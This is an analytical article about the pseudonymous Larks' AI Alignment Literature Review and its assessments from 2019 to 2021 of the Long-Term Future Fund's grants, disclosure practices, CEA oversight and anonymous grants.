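# Larks' AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison on the Long-Term Future Fund

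## The review, the fund, and how Larks judged a funder

The AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison was a yearly survey of AI safety research and the organisations behind it. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. A writer using the pseudonym Larks published the review each December from 2016 to 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. From 2019, Larks also assessed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations and made grants for work on the long-term future, much of it on AI safety. The fund has since closed, and the assessments describe it only as it was from 2019 to 2021.

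### The series and its author

Larks examined AI safety organisations closely so that donors with little time could choose sensibly between them, roughly as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does for global health. Larks also compared the task to a securities analyst's. The author mentions a background in institutional investment, and that background shows throughout the reviews. The 2016 review, for example, suggests that charity leaders hold question-and-answer evenings for donors when they travel, much as company executives visit their shareholders' offices.

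In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the field, had already published an assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a mathematical research group in Berkeley. But it had not compared a donation to MIRI with a donation to anyone else, and Larks could find nobody who had made such comparisons across the field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the start of Larks' series of reviews among the events of 2016.

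The job grew quickly, with Larks sending drafts to six organisations in 2016 and to at least 22 in 2021. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an admiring response to the fifth edition, calls summarising a year of research heroic in itself, and adds that drawing conclusions from it about where individuals might give is much harder. The review's discussion of the LTFF belongs to this harder part.

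### The fund

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, set up the LTFF in 2017 as one of four funds for different causes. Donors to each fund paid into a pool, and someone who knew the area well decided which people and projects should get the money. Larks used the term "capital allocator" for any organisation that chose where grants went, including Open Philanthropy.

Nick Beckstead, an officer at Open Philanthropy, at first ran the LTFF alone. Larks thought highly of him but wrote in 2017 that the health of the field should not depend on a single person. By Larks' account, the fund had made one smallish grant related to AI safety that year and kept the other 96% of its money. After two forum users, Henry Stanley and Evan Gaensbauer, criticised the funds in 2018, CEA changed the management and promised regular grant rounds. By the 2019 review, a committee led by Matt Wage, with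 Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu, was choosing the LTFF's grants.

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and its sister funds, began inside CEA, and CEA had to approve the grants. By the 2021 review, EA Funds operated independently, though it still reported to CEA's board.

### How Larks judged a research organisation

Larks started the assessment of an ordinary research group with its papers from that year. The year ran from December to November, because a review published in December would otherwise miss that month's work. Larks wrote a paragraph of summary and opinion on each paper covered in any detail. Some of these paragraphs were enthusiastic, and in others Larks admitted that the mathematics had been too hard to follow.

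The 2016 review gives the fullest account of Larks' criteria. Larks asked how much a paper added to understanding of the strategic situation, or how much progress it made on a problem that an advanced AI would have to face. Larks also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the paper anyway. MIRI did well on this test because hardly anyone else wanted to do its kind of mathematics. Larks gave little credit to conferences and public outreach. They are hard to measure, and Larks believed that progress would come mainly from persuading AI researchers, which good technical papers do better than campaigns.

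Larks then weighed each group's output against its budget. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that mostly wrote about strategy, spent about $117,000, while MIRI spent about $1.9m. Larks found the smaller group's productivity remarkable, without necessarily thinking its papers were better. Nobody can observe how much a paper on AI safety lowers the risk of disaster, whereas GiveWell can count years of life and an analyst can count profits. The weighing was therefore a matter of judgement, and Larks admitted to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

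Output divided by budget is an average, too. It tells a donor what the organisation's typical dollar bought, when the donor wants to know what one more dollar would buy. Larks handled part of this problem with a rough estimate of how badly each organisation needed money:

reserves in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's budget

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups with things their universities make difficult, such as hiring engineers. According to the 2021 review, BERI had about $2.4m in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $2.0m in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years at that rate.

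Larks used the result to judge how urgently a charity needed money. Charities like large reserves because a run of bad luck with donors could otherwise close them. Donors would rather the money were spent, and Larks also worried that a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince anyone of its value. From 2019, Larks treated about 18 months of reserves as enough. An organisation that has a year's money before its December fundraising will have that plus whatever it raises.

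The formula's result depends heavily on the spending figure in the denominator. AI Safety Support, which coached people entering the field, had $440,000 in 2021 and came out at 0.7 years, which made it look shorter of money than BERI. But that figure assumed it would raise its spending from $170,000 to $650,000, as planned. At its existing rate of spending, it had enough for more than two and a half years. Larks called these calculations "very naïve" and offered the figures as suggestive only, which seems right.

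Judging organisations by their past output favours old ones over new ones. Larks accepted this and defended it with an analogy from finance, where people who know the founders fund a start-up and the wider public buys shares later, once there is a record to inspect. By that reasoning, a distant donor should leave the newest projects to people who know them well. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help a donor who wants to support a lone researcher or a three-month-old project. A fund like the LTFF could fill that gap, if the donor could tell whether the fund was any good.

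### How Larks judged a funder

The reviews introduce capital allocators with a joke. Larks suggests that donors who find it too difficult to choose between organisations can have someone else choose for them. These donors no longer face the Organisation Evaluation Problem and need only solve the "dramatically simpler Organisation Evaluator Organisation Evaluation Problem".

Judging a fund manager is no simpler than judging projects. To tell whether a manager picks good projects, you need some idea of what a good project looks like, and you hired the manager because you lacked that idea. A manager who knows much more than you is more useful but also harder to check. Relying on Larks to assess the fund adds another layer of delegation. The 2019 review includes a map, drawn by Issa Rice, of chains of funders up to six links long. Larks partly withdraws the point, since most of the organizations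 on the map pass only a small part of their money down the chain. Larks thinks that too many middlemen weaken a donor's control, but that this is only a weak argument against delegating.

Larks' method for judging research groups was not much help with the LTFF, because the fund's product was other people's later work, which could take years to appear. For example, Larks thought it too early to judge the first class of Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellows in 2018, the year it was chosen, and was still scanning their publications for signs of safety research in 2021. The reserves formula was no more useful. A research group has salaries to pay next year and running out of cash would be a disaster, whereas a fund holds cash in order to give it away and can adjust its grants to fit what donors send. Larks gave no reserves figure for the LTFF.

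In 2016 Larks tried to judge another grantmaker, the Future of Life Institute, by the research it funded. Elon Musk had given the institute $10m to distribute, and Larks read more than 26 of the resulting papers before deciding that this was probably the wrong approach. Much of the money had gone to shorter-term research than safety donors might want, and the more valuable long-term projects tended to be at places like MIRI, which donors could support directly. If MIRI writes a good paper on someone else's grant, it is also far from obvious how much credit the grantmaker deserves.

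For the LTFF, Larks looked at the grants themselves, at the point when the managers made them. All three reviews from 2019 to 2021 sort the grants by type, including research by individuals, events, platforms, large organisations and training, which meant paying somebody to study. This mattered because Larks had views about which types a fund should support, and a list of several dozen recipients does not show at a glance where the money went.

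Larks then estimated that about two-thirds of the money went to AI in both 2020 and 2021. This mattered to the review's readers because the fund's remit was the long-term future in general, so a donor worried about AI in particular might be paying for other things. For 2021, Larks also estimated that 85% of the money went to grants Larks would have made too. Both 2021 figures give partial credit. For example, a grant partly about AI counts in part toward the AI share.

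The 85% figure measures how often Larks and the fund agreed, and both could be wrong. Perfect agreement would not be ideal either, because donors delegate partly in the hope that the manager will spot things they would have missed. Still, a reader who has followed Larks' opinions for some years can use the figure to judge roughly how the fund's taste compares, and a reader who disagrees with Larks can count it against the fund. For the 2021 review, Larks also saw some applications that the fund had narrowly rejected in one round. These are better evidence of what extra donations would fund, since the money would presumably have gone to those projects.

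Larks assessed the fund's managers last, noting who had joined and left, whether they were paid, and what personal dealings with them suggested. In 2020 Larks had met two new managers, Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave, and expected them to make good grants. Relying on personal impressions is a little at odds with Larks' warning elsewhere in the reviews against a "Great Man theory of investment", in which funders look for a brilliant person and back him. Larks thought this approach rewarded smooth talkers and friends of the funder, and preferred to look at historical results. But a committee with new members and a short history has few results to look at, so some judgement of character was probably unavoidable.

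### Limits and conflicts of interest

Most of the evidence was public, so readers could check most of the reasoning. Larks read what the organisations published and emailed them a few simple questions, but warned that much of the important discussion took place in private documents that outsiders never saw. Readers could check less of the reasoning about the LTFF, because Larks withheld the exact percentages for each type of grant, explaining that the classification was informal. This avoids overstating the precision of the numbers, but it means nobody else can redo the sorting and see where their results differ.

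Larks also showed draft sections to the organisations under review. The LTFF is listed as a recipient for 2020 and 2021, but not for 2019. Sharing drafts is a good way to catch factual errors, but it also lets the subject argue with the review before publication, and readers cannot tell what changed as a result.

Larks started out fairly strict about personal ties between analysts and the organisations they assess. In the 2016 review, Larks called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI painful to read, and wrote that analysts should not normally share a house with the people they analyse. Larks' own early disclosures were specific, listing a summer fellowship at MIRI under its former name, a little volunteering at an arm of CEA, and friends at several of the organisations. In 2019 Larks declined to evaluate two other funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing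 Fund, because of conflicts of interest, but did evaluate the LTFF.

By 2021 this approach no longer worked. Larks reported a large number of conflicts, could not disclose some of them because of a separate ethical obligation, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review, including the LTFF. Larks also knew two of the fund's four permanent managers, Bergal and Habryka, reasonably well. The warning was candid but hard to act on. Readers who didn't know where the conflicts were could not discount the praise of a particular organisation, as they could if they knew that an analyst had once worked at MIRI. They had to discount everything by the same unknown amount, or rely on the parts of the argument that did not depend on trusting Larks. For this reason, Larks declined to call the 2021 donation decision a recommendation.

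Every year Larks wrote that decision in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so that LTFF becomes YGSS. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher again restores the text, and many free websites will do it. Larks wanted readers to weigh the evidence and reach their own view before seeing where Larks was donating, and rot13 kept them from reading the answer by accident. But Larks' opinions of the fund, its grants and its managers appeared in plain English earlier in the review.

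## What the reviews said about the fund's grants

Larks was unimpressed with the LTFF at first because it gave away so little money, and doubted that the changes CEA promised in 2018 would solve the underlying problem. Larks reasoned that the fund had presumably already come across plenty of possible grants, and would have made them if it was really meant to give money more readily than Open Philanthropy did. Larks acknowledged that a larger team might find more ideas that nobody would object to.

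### The verdict from 2019 to 2021

The 2019 review explains this early scepticism more fully. Beckstead already had access to far more money at Open Philanthropy than the LTFF could offer. His grants from the fund were infrequent and conservative, going to large organisations that donors could assess for themselves. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, described the same period similarly, saying that the first two rounds went mostly to established organisations, without informative explanations.

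By the end of 2019, Larks had come to view the fund more favorably. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists $875,150 for 21 recipients, and its *August 2019* (2019) report lists another $415,697 for 13. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after the first of these rounds had closed, so the new committee reopened applications for two weeks. An ordinary donor would never have come across many of the recipients. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, for example, received $19,000 to work out how people can quickly orient themselves in an unfamiliar field. Daniel Demski received $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and make decisions.

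Larks thought most of the 2019 grants were at least plausibly valuable and many were quite good. He repeated that judgement almost word for word in 2020 and 2021, although the figures changed.

| Year | Total granted | Share to AI | Share to large organisations | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $1.3m in the two published rounds | no figure | over a quarter | Center for Applied Rationality, $300,000 recommended |
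| 2020 | about $1.5m | about two-thirds | over a third | Richard Ngo's PhD, $150,000 |
| 2021 | about $4.96m | 66% | no figure | Philip Tetlock and colleagues' forecasting work, $572,000 |

The Center for Applied Rationality, which tries to improve how people reason, got only half of that $300,000 from the fund because CEA did not approve the second of its two grants.

Larks found nothing "totally egregious" in the 2020 grants. Larks questioned only one of the grants unrelated to AI, a subsidy for a therapist to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. At the very least, it seemed a better fit for one of the LTFF's sister funds.

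In 2021 the fund's small team gave away more than three times as much as in the year before, and Larks would have made grants covering 85% of the total. Larks would have spent the rest, about $740,000, differently. The equivalent figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, was 75%. Both figures are rough estimates, so a gap of ten points is weak evidence of a difference between the funds. The figures also overlap a little, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest grant that year was $2.1m to the LTFF.

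The narrowly rejected applications from May 2021 included some decent projects that Larks would have been happy to fund. This suggests that the LTFF could have spent more without a sharp drop in quality, at least in that round.

### Large organisations and the "tax" on donors

In all three years, Larks complained that too much of the money went to large organisations. Donors can look up and compare charities that publicly ask for donations themselves, but it is much harder for them to find a lone researcher who needs $30,000. Larks thought that many people gave to the LTFF specifically to reach such projects, and would have to regard the money that went to large organisations as a mild "tax".

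Two of the biggest grants illustrate what Larks meant. In 2020 the fund gave $100,000 to MIRI, which had planned to spend $6.8m that year and had its own donation page. In 2021 it gave $250,000 to BERI, which was asking the public for money at the time. Larks had reviewed both charities at length, so readers of the reviews had little need for a fund manager to find them.

How much a donor loses depends on what she would have done with the money herself. Take a donor with $10,000 (the numbers here are invented). She would like $7,000 to reach small projects and $3,000 to go to her favourite large organisation, and she gives everything to a fund that spends 30% on large organisations. If the fund picks her favourite, she gets exactly what she wanted and pays no tax at all. If it picks a different one that she considers half as good, her $3,000 does only $1,500 worth of good by her own estimate,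 and she has lost 15% of her donation. If it splits the $3,000 evenly between the two, she loses 7.5%. In general:

tax = share spent on large organisations × part of that share she would have placed elsewhere × value lost on each misplaced dollar

A donor who wanted to support only small projects does worse, because for her every dollar granted to a large organisation is misplaced. Neither donor can plan with much confidence for how much of their money will go to grants they don't want, since they donate before the managers choose the grants.

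The argument is most open to challenge on the last term in the formula. As Larks acknowledged, the managers presumably gave to MIRI because they thought it was a good use of money. If they know more than the donor, their choice may be better than hers, in which case the "tax" is a gain. Someone who trusts the managers to choose between strangers has some reason to trust them about MIRI too. But so much is public about a large charity that the managers probably have the least advantage over a careful donor there. I think Larks was right about where the fund was most useful, and right to call the loss mild.

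One reader of the 2020 review thought the point reasonable but did not feel taxed. They were happy for the managers to give to an established organisation if the managers thought it could use the money best, as long as a meaningful part of the fund went to projects the reader would not have heard of. On that view, a donor is paying for the managers' judgement, so it is not very disappointing for a third of the money to go to organisations the donor already knows.

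The managers largely accepted Larks' premise. According to the same commenter, they seemed to agree in a public question session in 2020 that they had an advantage over other funders in supporting individuals and smaller projects. In *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020), they said they wanted to keep focusing on such grants. Larks quoted this and noted, with some disappointment, that the share going to large organisations appeared to have risen since 2019. Larks also conceded that some of the organisations counted in the 2020 figure were small, so the comparison is rough.

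The managers preferred small projects, but a shortage of good ones may have led them to give more to large ones. Habryka planned to step back from some of the fund's work in 2020 because he felt the remaining opportunities had become less valuable. If he was right, a ban on large organisations would have led the fund to support weaker small projects or leave money in the bank, which Larks had complained about in 2017. However, the managers turned down good applications in May 2021 that could have used some of the money that went to BERI, which is evidence against a shortage. Larks never said how many of these applications there were or how much they would have cost, so it is hard to tell to what extent the fund could have managed without giving to large organisations.

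Even so, the fund had changed considerably. Gaensbauer, one of its critics in 2018, counted the 2019 grants himself and classed 73% as "counterfactually unique". Larks thought this category was roughly the same as all the grants that had not gone to organisations.

### Grants to individuals

Larks was most excited by grants for individual research, events and platforms, and was "somewhat sceptical" of training grants. In 2019, for example, the fund gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year "leveling up" various technical skills. Larks did not explain the scepticism, but it fits the way Larks judged everyone else. Strangers can read the paper or blog post that a successful research grant produces, but it may take years to find out whether someone who became more capable through a year of study goes on to do anything useful.

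Larks was keener on doctoral students. He ended the 2019 review by wishing for more grants to people who wanted to do PhDs in the area, since individual donors had few practical ways to support them. The fund did move in this direction, though not necessarily because of Larks. Ngo's PhD was the largest grant of 2020, and in 2021 Amon Elders and Kristaps Zilgalvis each received $250,000 for theirs, together about a tenth of the money the fund granted that year.

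Being keen on PhDs but doubtful about training is a little odd, because a PhD is several years of training. The difference may be that a university has to admit the student, supervise the work and examine it. Even so, a funder can pay for a doctorate and get no safety research. In 2020 Larks found that over half of the first class of Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in the previous two years. Only one had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy had not intended those fellowships specifically for safety work, so a fund that chose students for that purpose ought to do better.

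Larks was enthusiastic about individual researchers but also strongly preferred track records. A grant to a lone researcher early in a career looks a lot like finding a clever person and backing them, which Larks had warned funders about. Larks' rule of leaving the newest recipients to funders who know them well reconciles the two views. A fund manager who works in the field can read a draft, ask a colleague about the applicant and tell whether a research plan makes sense.

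If that is the case for the fund, then much depends on what the managers know. They seem to have thought so too, explaining in *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* that they had looked for new colleagues with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research so that they could evaluate applications in those areas carefully. Bergal and Gleave each worked on one grant round as a trial before joining.

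The people who know a researcher's work best are often the researcher's friends. Larks thought that even well-informed funders should rely more on past results than they did, to help overcome their biases. In 2019 Larks also worried that some of the LTFF's money might fund sinecures for people already in the community. A year earlier Larks had suggested avoiding the problem by paying individual researchers after they had done useful work, with no application process. This would remove most of the guesswork the LTFF faced by paying in advance, but it only helps people who can afford to work unpaid until a funder notices them.

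### How the early grants turned out

In 2021, Sempere checked how good some of those guesses had been. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who was also a part-time manager of the fund that year. Sempere looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and rated what he found against what one might have expected from the grant. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

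| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 rated grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. The counts match that range only if the total includes the five grants he did not rate, which gives 39% of the grants and 33% of the money. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A funder looking for a few big successes should expect a fair number of failures.

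The result depends heavily on six grants that Sempere found very little about, which account for over a third of the money. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. He was at first inclined to count missing information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two of his assessments in full, and they show how much judgement went into the ratings. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He noted that views matter less than whether the videos lead anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which is hard to measure.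 The fund had also given Vyacheslav Matyuhin $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere could not read the centre's Russian website and relied largely on Matyuhin, who told him the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

Readers cannot check the other 21 ratings. Sempere showed the full version to some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, partly because a mistaken bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He had no inside information and mostly did not contact recipients. As commenters pointed out, he covered only the new committee's first rounds, when the fund was much smaller than when Larks assessed it in 2021.

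Larks called the retrospective excellent and read it as generally quite positive for the LTFF. That reading is fair but generous. Nobody had done the same exercise for another funder, so there was no way to tell whether 48% was good. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor its large donors had already tried something similar.

Sempere also observed that recipients who had already done the kind of thing they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better than the rest. He gave no separate figures for this, and the numbers must be small. Still, the observation supports Larks' preference for individuals with track records and gives some reason to doubt training grants, which tend to go to people who are not yet doing the work. Sempere noted that it also suggests a system in which people work for free until they have proved themselves, which he thought had drawbacks.

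The other outside evidence Larks cited was *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), in which John Wentworth, who works on alignment and the theory of agency, described his own career. He expected to make about $90,000 that year while setting his own research agenda. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually had a decision within a month or so. He thought the LTFF kept its application simple and its decisions fairly quick because it cared more about useful work than about looking prestigious. He warned that applicants who tried to sound impressive without doing anything useful should expect an unfriendly reception.

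Larks concluded from Wentworth's guide that the LTFF had been crucial in making independent safety research a viable occupation, and counted this as a very major point in the fund's favour. In 2018 Larks had complained that researchers were either employed by an organisation or not employed at all, but Wentworth was making a decent living independently. Wentworth had received LTFF grants, and people who tried independent research and gave up are less likely to write guides to it. His account is good evidence that the job had become possible, but whether the LTFF was crucial to it depends on who else would have paid him.

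## What the reviews said about disclosure and oversight

Few donors had time to follow up on the LTFF's grants as Sempere did, but Larks valued two checks that gave donors some protection. The managers published their reasons for making grants, which let donors judge the managers, and CEA could refuse to pay for a grant. Both checks were weaker in 2021 than in 2019.

### Write-ups and what they cost

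In the 2019 review, Larks praised Habryka for his long and open explanations and admired his intellectual integrity. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted its April recommendations on the forum. The manager most enthusiastic about each grant usually wrote it up, and the write-ups varied a lot. Wage wrote two sentences about a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy. The managers thought well of Avin's past work, and several people they trusted had recommended him.

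Habryka wrote most of the others, at much greater length. He typically quoted the application, gave his reasons and listed his doubts. Alex Turner, for example, received $30,000 to work on limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka liked how Turner had taught himself the field in public, but thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant without the endorsement of researchers he trusted, who disagreed with him. He felt least confident about giving Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study, and wrote that with slightly more time he would have talked to Lummis first.

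Habryka said he had tried to give the reasons that drove his decisions, even when others would have been easier to defend in public. Those reasons make a write-up useful for judging a manager. The Turner write-up shows that Habryka will defer to other researchers against his own view of the work, which a polished case for Turner's research would have hidden. Donors can then decide whether that is a good habit.

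In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, Habryka warned that anyone who added up his criticisms would get the wrong idea, because he thought very highly of the grant round overall. He also estimated, very roughly, that the round was 25% less cost-effective than April's.

The write-ups also told donors about personal ties. Zhu, who recommended the grant for Stag Lynn's year of study, reported that Lynn was living with him at the time and helping him with odd jobs. Habryka therefore added his own assessment of Lynn, which was only somewhat more independent because, as the write-up showed, he had dealt with Lynn before and liked him.

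Some readers were delighted. One disagreed with several of the April grants but thought significantly better of the fund after reading the explanations. Others attacked particular grants, sometimes rudely, which led to an argument about whether the critics were punishing openness. Habryka had much more to defend than a manager who explained nothing. One commenter pointed out that he now had to defend 14 detailed write-ups, which was unlikely to encourage him to produce more.

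Another commenter compared the critics to a parent who asks "why don't you ever call me?" when their grown-up child finally phones. This commenter expected the hostility to discourage people from becoming grantmakers, even more from publishing their reasons, and most of all from answering questions. Applicants might also stop letting managers discuss them in public.

A commenter argued that grantmakers had so much influence that they needed to hear all criticism, even if it was made in bad faith. Someone replied that, under a post with more than 100 comments, the managers would benefit more from better criticism than from more of it. One suggestion was that critics should name a rule that would have prevented a bad grant, such as a ban on granting to friends. This would have kept most of the benefit of scrutiny while making it less personal.

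Habryka was quite happy with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well. But he was unusually willing to put up with complaints, as the commenter with the parent analogy noted, so his reaction is weak evidence of how the next manager would respond.

The write-ups did get shorter. In January 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, 2020) covered the 15 grants of the November 2019 round, worth $471,000, mostly in a paragraph or two each. Habryka explained that the managers had been busy with restructuring, fundraising and a discussion of the fund's scope, and said he planned to publish fuller reasoning within a few weeks. He did not mention harsh comments. After the August round, he had said he might spend less time on write-ups and more on finding out how past grants had gone, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

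Still, donors could check less of the reasoning in the short versions. Habryka relied mostly on referrals and testimonials, which readers could not see, when he recommended $10,000 for Joe Collman to investigate a proposed AI safety technique. For Wentworth's $30,000 grant, he could point to a long record of public posts.

Outsiders could find errors even in a short write-up. One reader noticed that Habryka had listed a novelist's grant as $23,000 in one place and $20,000 in another, and had described a grant for a British parliamentary group as money for writing fiction. An editor fixed both errors within two days. In the same comments, Habryka quoted Larks' argument against funding large organisations and called it reasonably compelling, though it was not his main reason for preferring small projects.

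### CEA's power to refuse a grant

Formally, the managers only recommended grants. CEA then checked that each one fitted its charitable objectives and was practical to pay. Habryka guessed that one or two of the 23 recommendations from April 2019 might fail for practical reasons. Larks was more interested in the chance for someone outside the committee to stop a bad grant.

The 2019 review describes two refusals by CEA. One was of the second $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which a private donor paid instead. The fund's August report does not mention that CEA had refused anything, and lists the grant under applicants who had found other funding or moved to a different project. Both accounts could be true if the private donor stepped in after CEA declined. But a donor who relied on the fund's report would not have known that CEA had refused the fund's largest recommendation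 of the round.

Larks did not name the other grant. Forum users had criticised it harshly after the first round of 2019, and Larks agreed with them. It went to CEA again in the second round anyway, and CEA rejected it on its merits. The grant was only 1.3% of the year's total, but it prompted Larks' worry about sinecures. Larks thought the risk might not matter much if CEA consistently blocked such grants.

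In this case, donors could read about the grant and object, but their objections did not keep it from being proposed again. The managers did not stop it either, although Habryka had explained that any of them could veto a recommendation. Someone with power over the money and some distance from the committee had to stop it.

According to Larks, private donors eventually paid for everything CEA refused to fund in 2019. Larks did not see this as a problem for the LTFF's donors, whose money remained available for other grants. That reasoning is good enough if a refused project was merely a waste, but not if it was likely to do harm, because CEA's refusal only changed who paid for it.

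As far as Larks knew, CEA approved every recommendation in 2020. By 2021, with EA Funds more independent, Larks understood that CEA's approval had become largely a formality, and called the loss of this quality control a shame. In the 2021 review, Larks recalled only one earlier veto, of a grant widely agreed to be bad. Larks had counted two in the 2019 review, and may have stopped counting the Center for Applied Rationality's grant as a veto.

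One or two refusals in several years is little evidence that donors lost an important protection. The managers may have decided against some weak grants because they expected CEA to object. If so, CEA's power to refuse grants did more good than the refusals alone, but outsiders had no way to tell.

### Anonymous grants

In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers agreed not to name a person they had recommended for a grant, who had taken money from another source and asked to remain anonymous. The managers added that they would have published the name if the fund had paid for the grant.

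In 2020 the fund's managers made an exception for a PhD student, who received roughly 3% of the money granted that year. Larks was fairly confident that this was a decent grant, because the managers had explained its purpose, reported no conflicts of interest and asked an additional outside reviewer to assess the application. They also said the student had a strong track record in technical AI safety, and Larks could not think of anyone fitting that description whom it would have been a severe mistake to fund. Larks also sympathised with the student's wish for privacy, since outsiders might find both the funders and the purpose of the grant weird.

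Larks objected to anonymous grants as a practice. If donors don't know who received a grant, they can't look up the person's work or tell the managers about a problem they have missed. They also have to take the managers' word that there is no conflict of interest. If Zhu had not disclosed Lynn's living arrangements, anyone else who knew about them could have spoken up, whereas only people the managers choose to consult can do so when a grant is anonymous.

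Larks had already faced a similar problem with MIRI, which announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Donors will attract charlatans if they support anyone who claims to be doing important secret work, but refusing to support such work puts pressure on researchers to publish things that might be dangerous. The fund's handling of the PhD student was a fairly good compromise, because the managers withheld the student's name but gave donors most of the other information they would want. If the grant had turned out to be worthless, donors would have lost about three cents of each dollar the fund granted that year.

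By the 2021 review, the fund had adopted a general policy of letting people apply anonymously. Larks understood why the managers did not want to lose good applicants who disliked publicity, but found the weaker oversight "definitely a bit concerning". How much it mattered would depend on how many people applied anonymously and how fully the managers described their grants, and Larks gave no figures for either.

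### The complaint of 2021

Larks had been patient with the fund's earlier lapses, attributing them to the fund being small and run by volunteers. The website had shown wrong numbers, and the fund had sometimes said it had released information when it had not, or the reverse. By 2021, however, CEA could use a grant from Open Philanthropy to pay the managers, and the fund had said it intended to disclose more, so Larks expected a significant improvement.

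In the April 2019 discussion, one commenter had already proposed paying managers to answer questions about their grants, so that answering would be part of the job and not depend on goodwill. Habryka replied that money would make little difference to him or to most of his colleagues, which is consistent with what happened in 2021.

When Larks checked the fund's website on 20 December 2021, the most recent round listed was April's, although there had apparently been two since. The figure for total payouts "to date" was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth around $3.5m, or about 70% of Larks' estimate of the fund's total grants for 2021. Larks also found no mention of the temporary managers who had helped choose the grants, among them Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Luisa Rodriguez. Donors could read a write-up of a round in May, but they would have had to contact the fund to learn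 about anything later.

Larks found these gaps more worrying than the anonymity policy because they looked like carelessness. The gaps were also much bigger. The anonymous grant of 2020 was only 3% of the year's money, and donors still knew what it was for, but a donor who looked at the website in December 2021 would not have known that most of the year's grants existed. One could still argue that the policy was more worrying, since a deliberate policy tends to stay, whereas somebody could update the website in an afternoon.

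The fund had some excuse for not explaining every grant, since it was making far more than before and 55 write-ups in the style of April 2019 would have taken a great deal of the managers' time. But a list of names and amounts would not have taken long. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had published the results of two rounds that year, worth nearly four times as much as everything the LTFF granted.

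Larks concluded that donors had much less accurate information for evaluating the LTFF than in earlier years. The managers had privately shared drafts about their recent activities with Larks, who was grateful but thought that all donors should ideally have had the same material. The lack of public information also weakens the favourable figures in the 2021 review. Larks reported agreeing with 85% of the fund's spending, but readers could not examine most of the grants to see whether they agreed. They had to trust Larks, who had undisclosed conflicts of interest that year.

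The managers had received a draft, but none of the 18 comments under the 2021 review on the Effective Altruism Forum deals with the LTFF's disclosure. People from other organizations did reply there. A co-founder of the research group Ought answered a question about its work, and someone from BERI corrected a detail about its board.

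## How donors used the reviews, and how the reviews and the fund ended

### Where Larks gave

Larks planned to give to the LTFF in 2019, 2020 and 2021, despite the 2021 complaint about disclosure. Larks announced these decisions in passages encoded with rot13, which named the fund as one of four choices at first and later as the only one. The reviews don't give the amounts.

In 2019 Larks called the planned donation to the LTFF "a major difference from previous years". Larks hadn't agreed with all of the fund's grants, but thought it let small donors support small projects they could not otherwise reach. This seemed especially valuable because many of the best large organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, already had plenty of money. The other three recipients were the research group Ought, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research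 group at Berkeley.

Larks planned significant donations to CHAI and the LTFF in 2020, and probably one to BERI. Larks was a little worried about who might leave when the fund separated from CEA, and still disliked the fund's grants to organisations that could raise money themselves, but knew of no other practical way for small donors to fund small projects. Larks chose the fund partly for its merits and partly for lack of alternatives, so a donor who personally knew a few good independent researchers had less reason to do the same.

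By 2021 Larks named only the LTFF, with BERI as the probable second choice. Many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans. Larks also made a new argument for the fund: it should have more money than it strictly needed, so that skilled people could count on making a career out of its grants. People who leave a job to do independent research have to worry about what happens when their first grant runs out. The LTFF was still some way from offering that security, since it had turned down decent applications in May.

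One commenter, also writing in rot13, wished that Larks had named a favourite among the organisations that do their own research, in case the LTFF and BERI were not an option. The commenter thought this would be useful to larger funders and to the LTFF itself. This is a good point, because the fund's managers learned from Larks' donation that Larks trusted them, but not where Larks would have sent the money.

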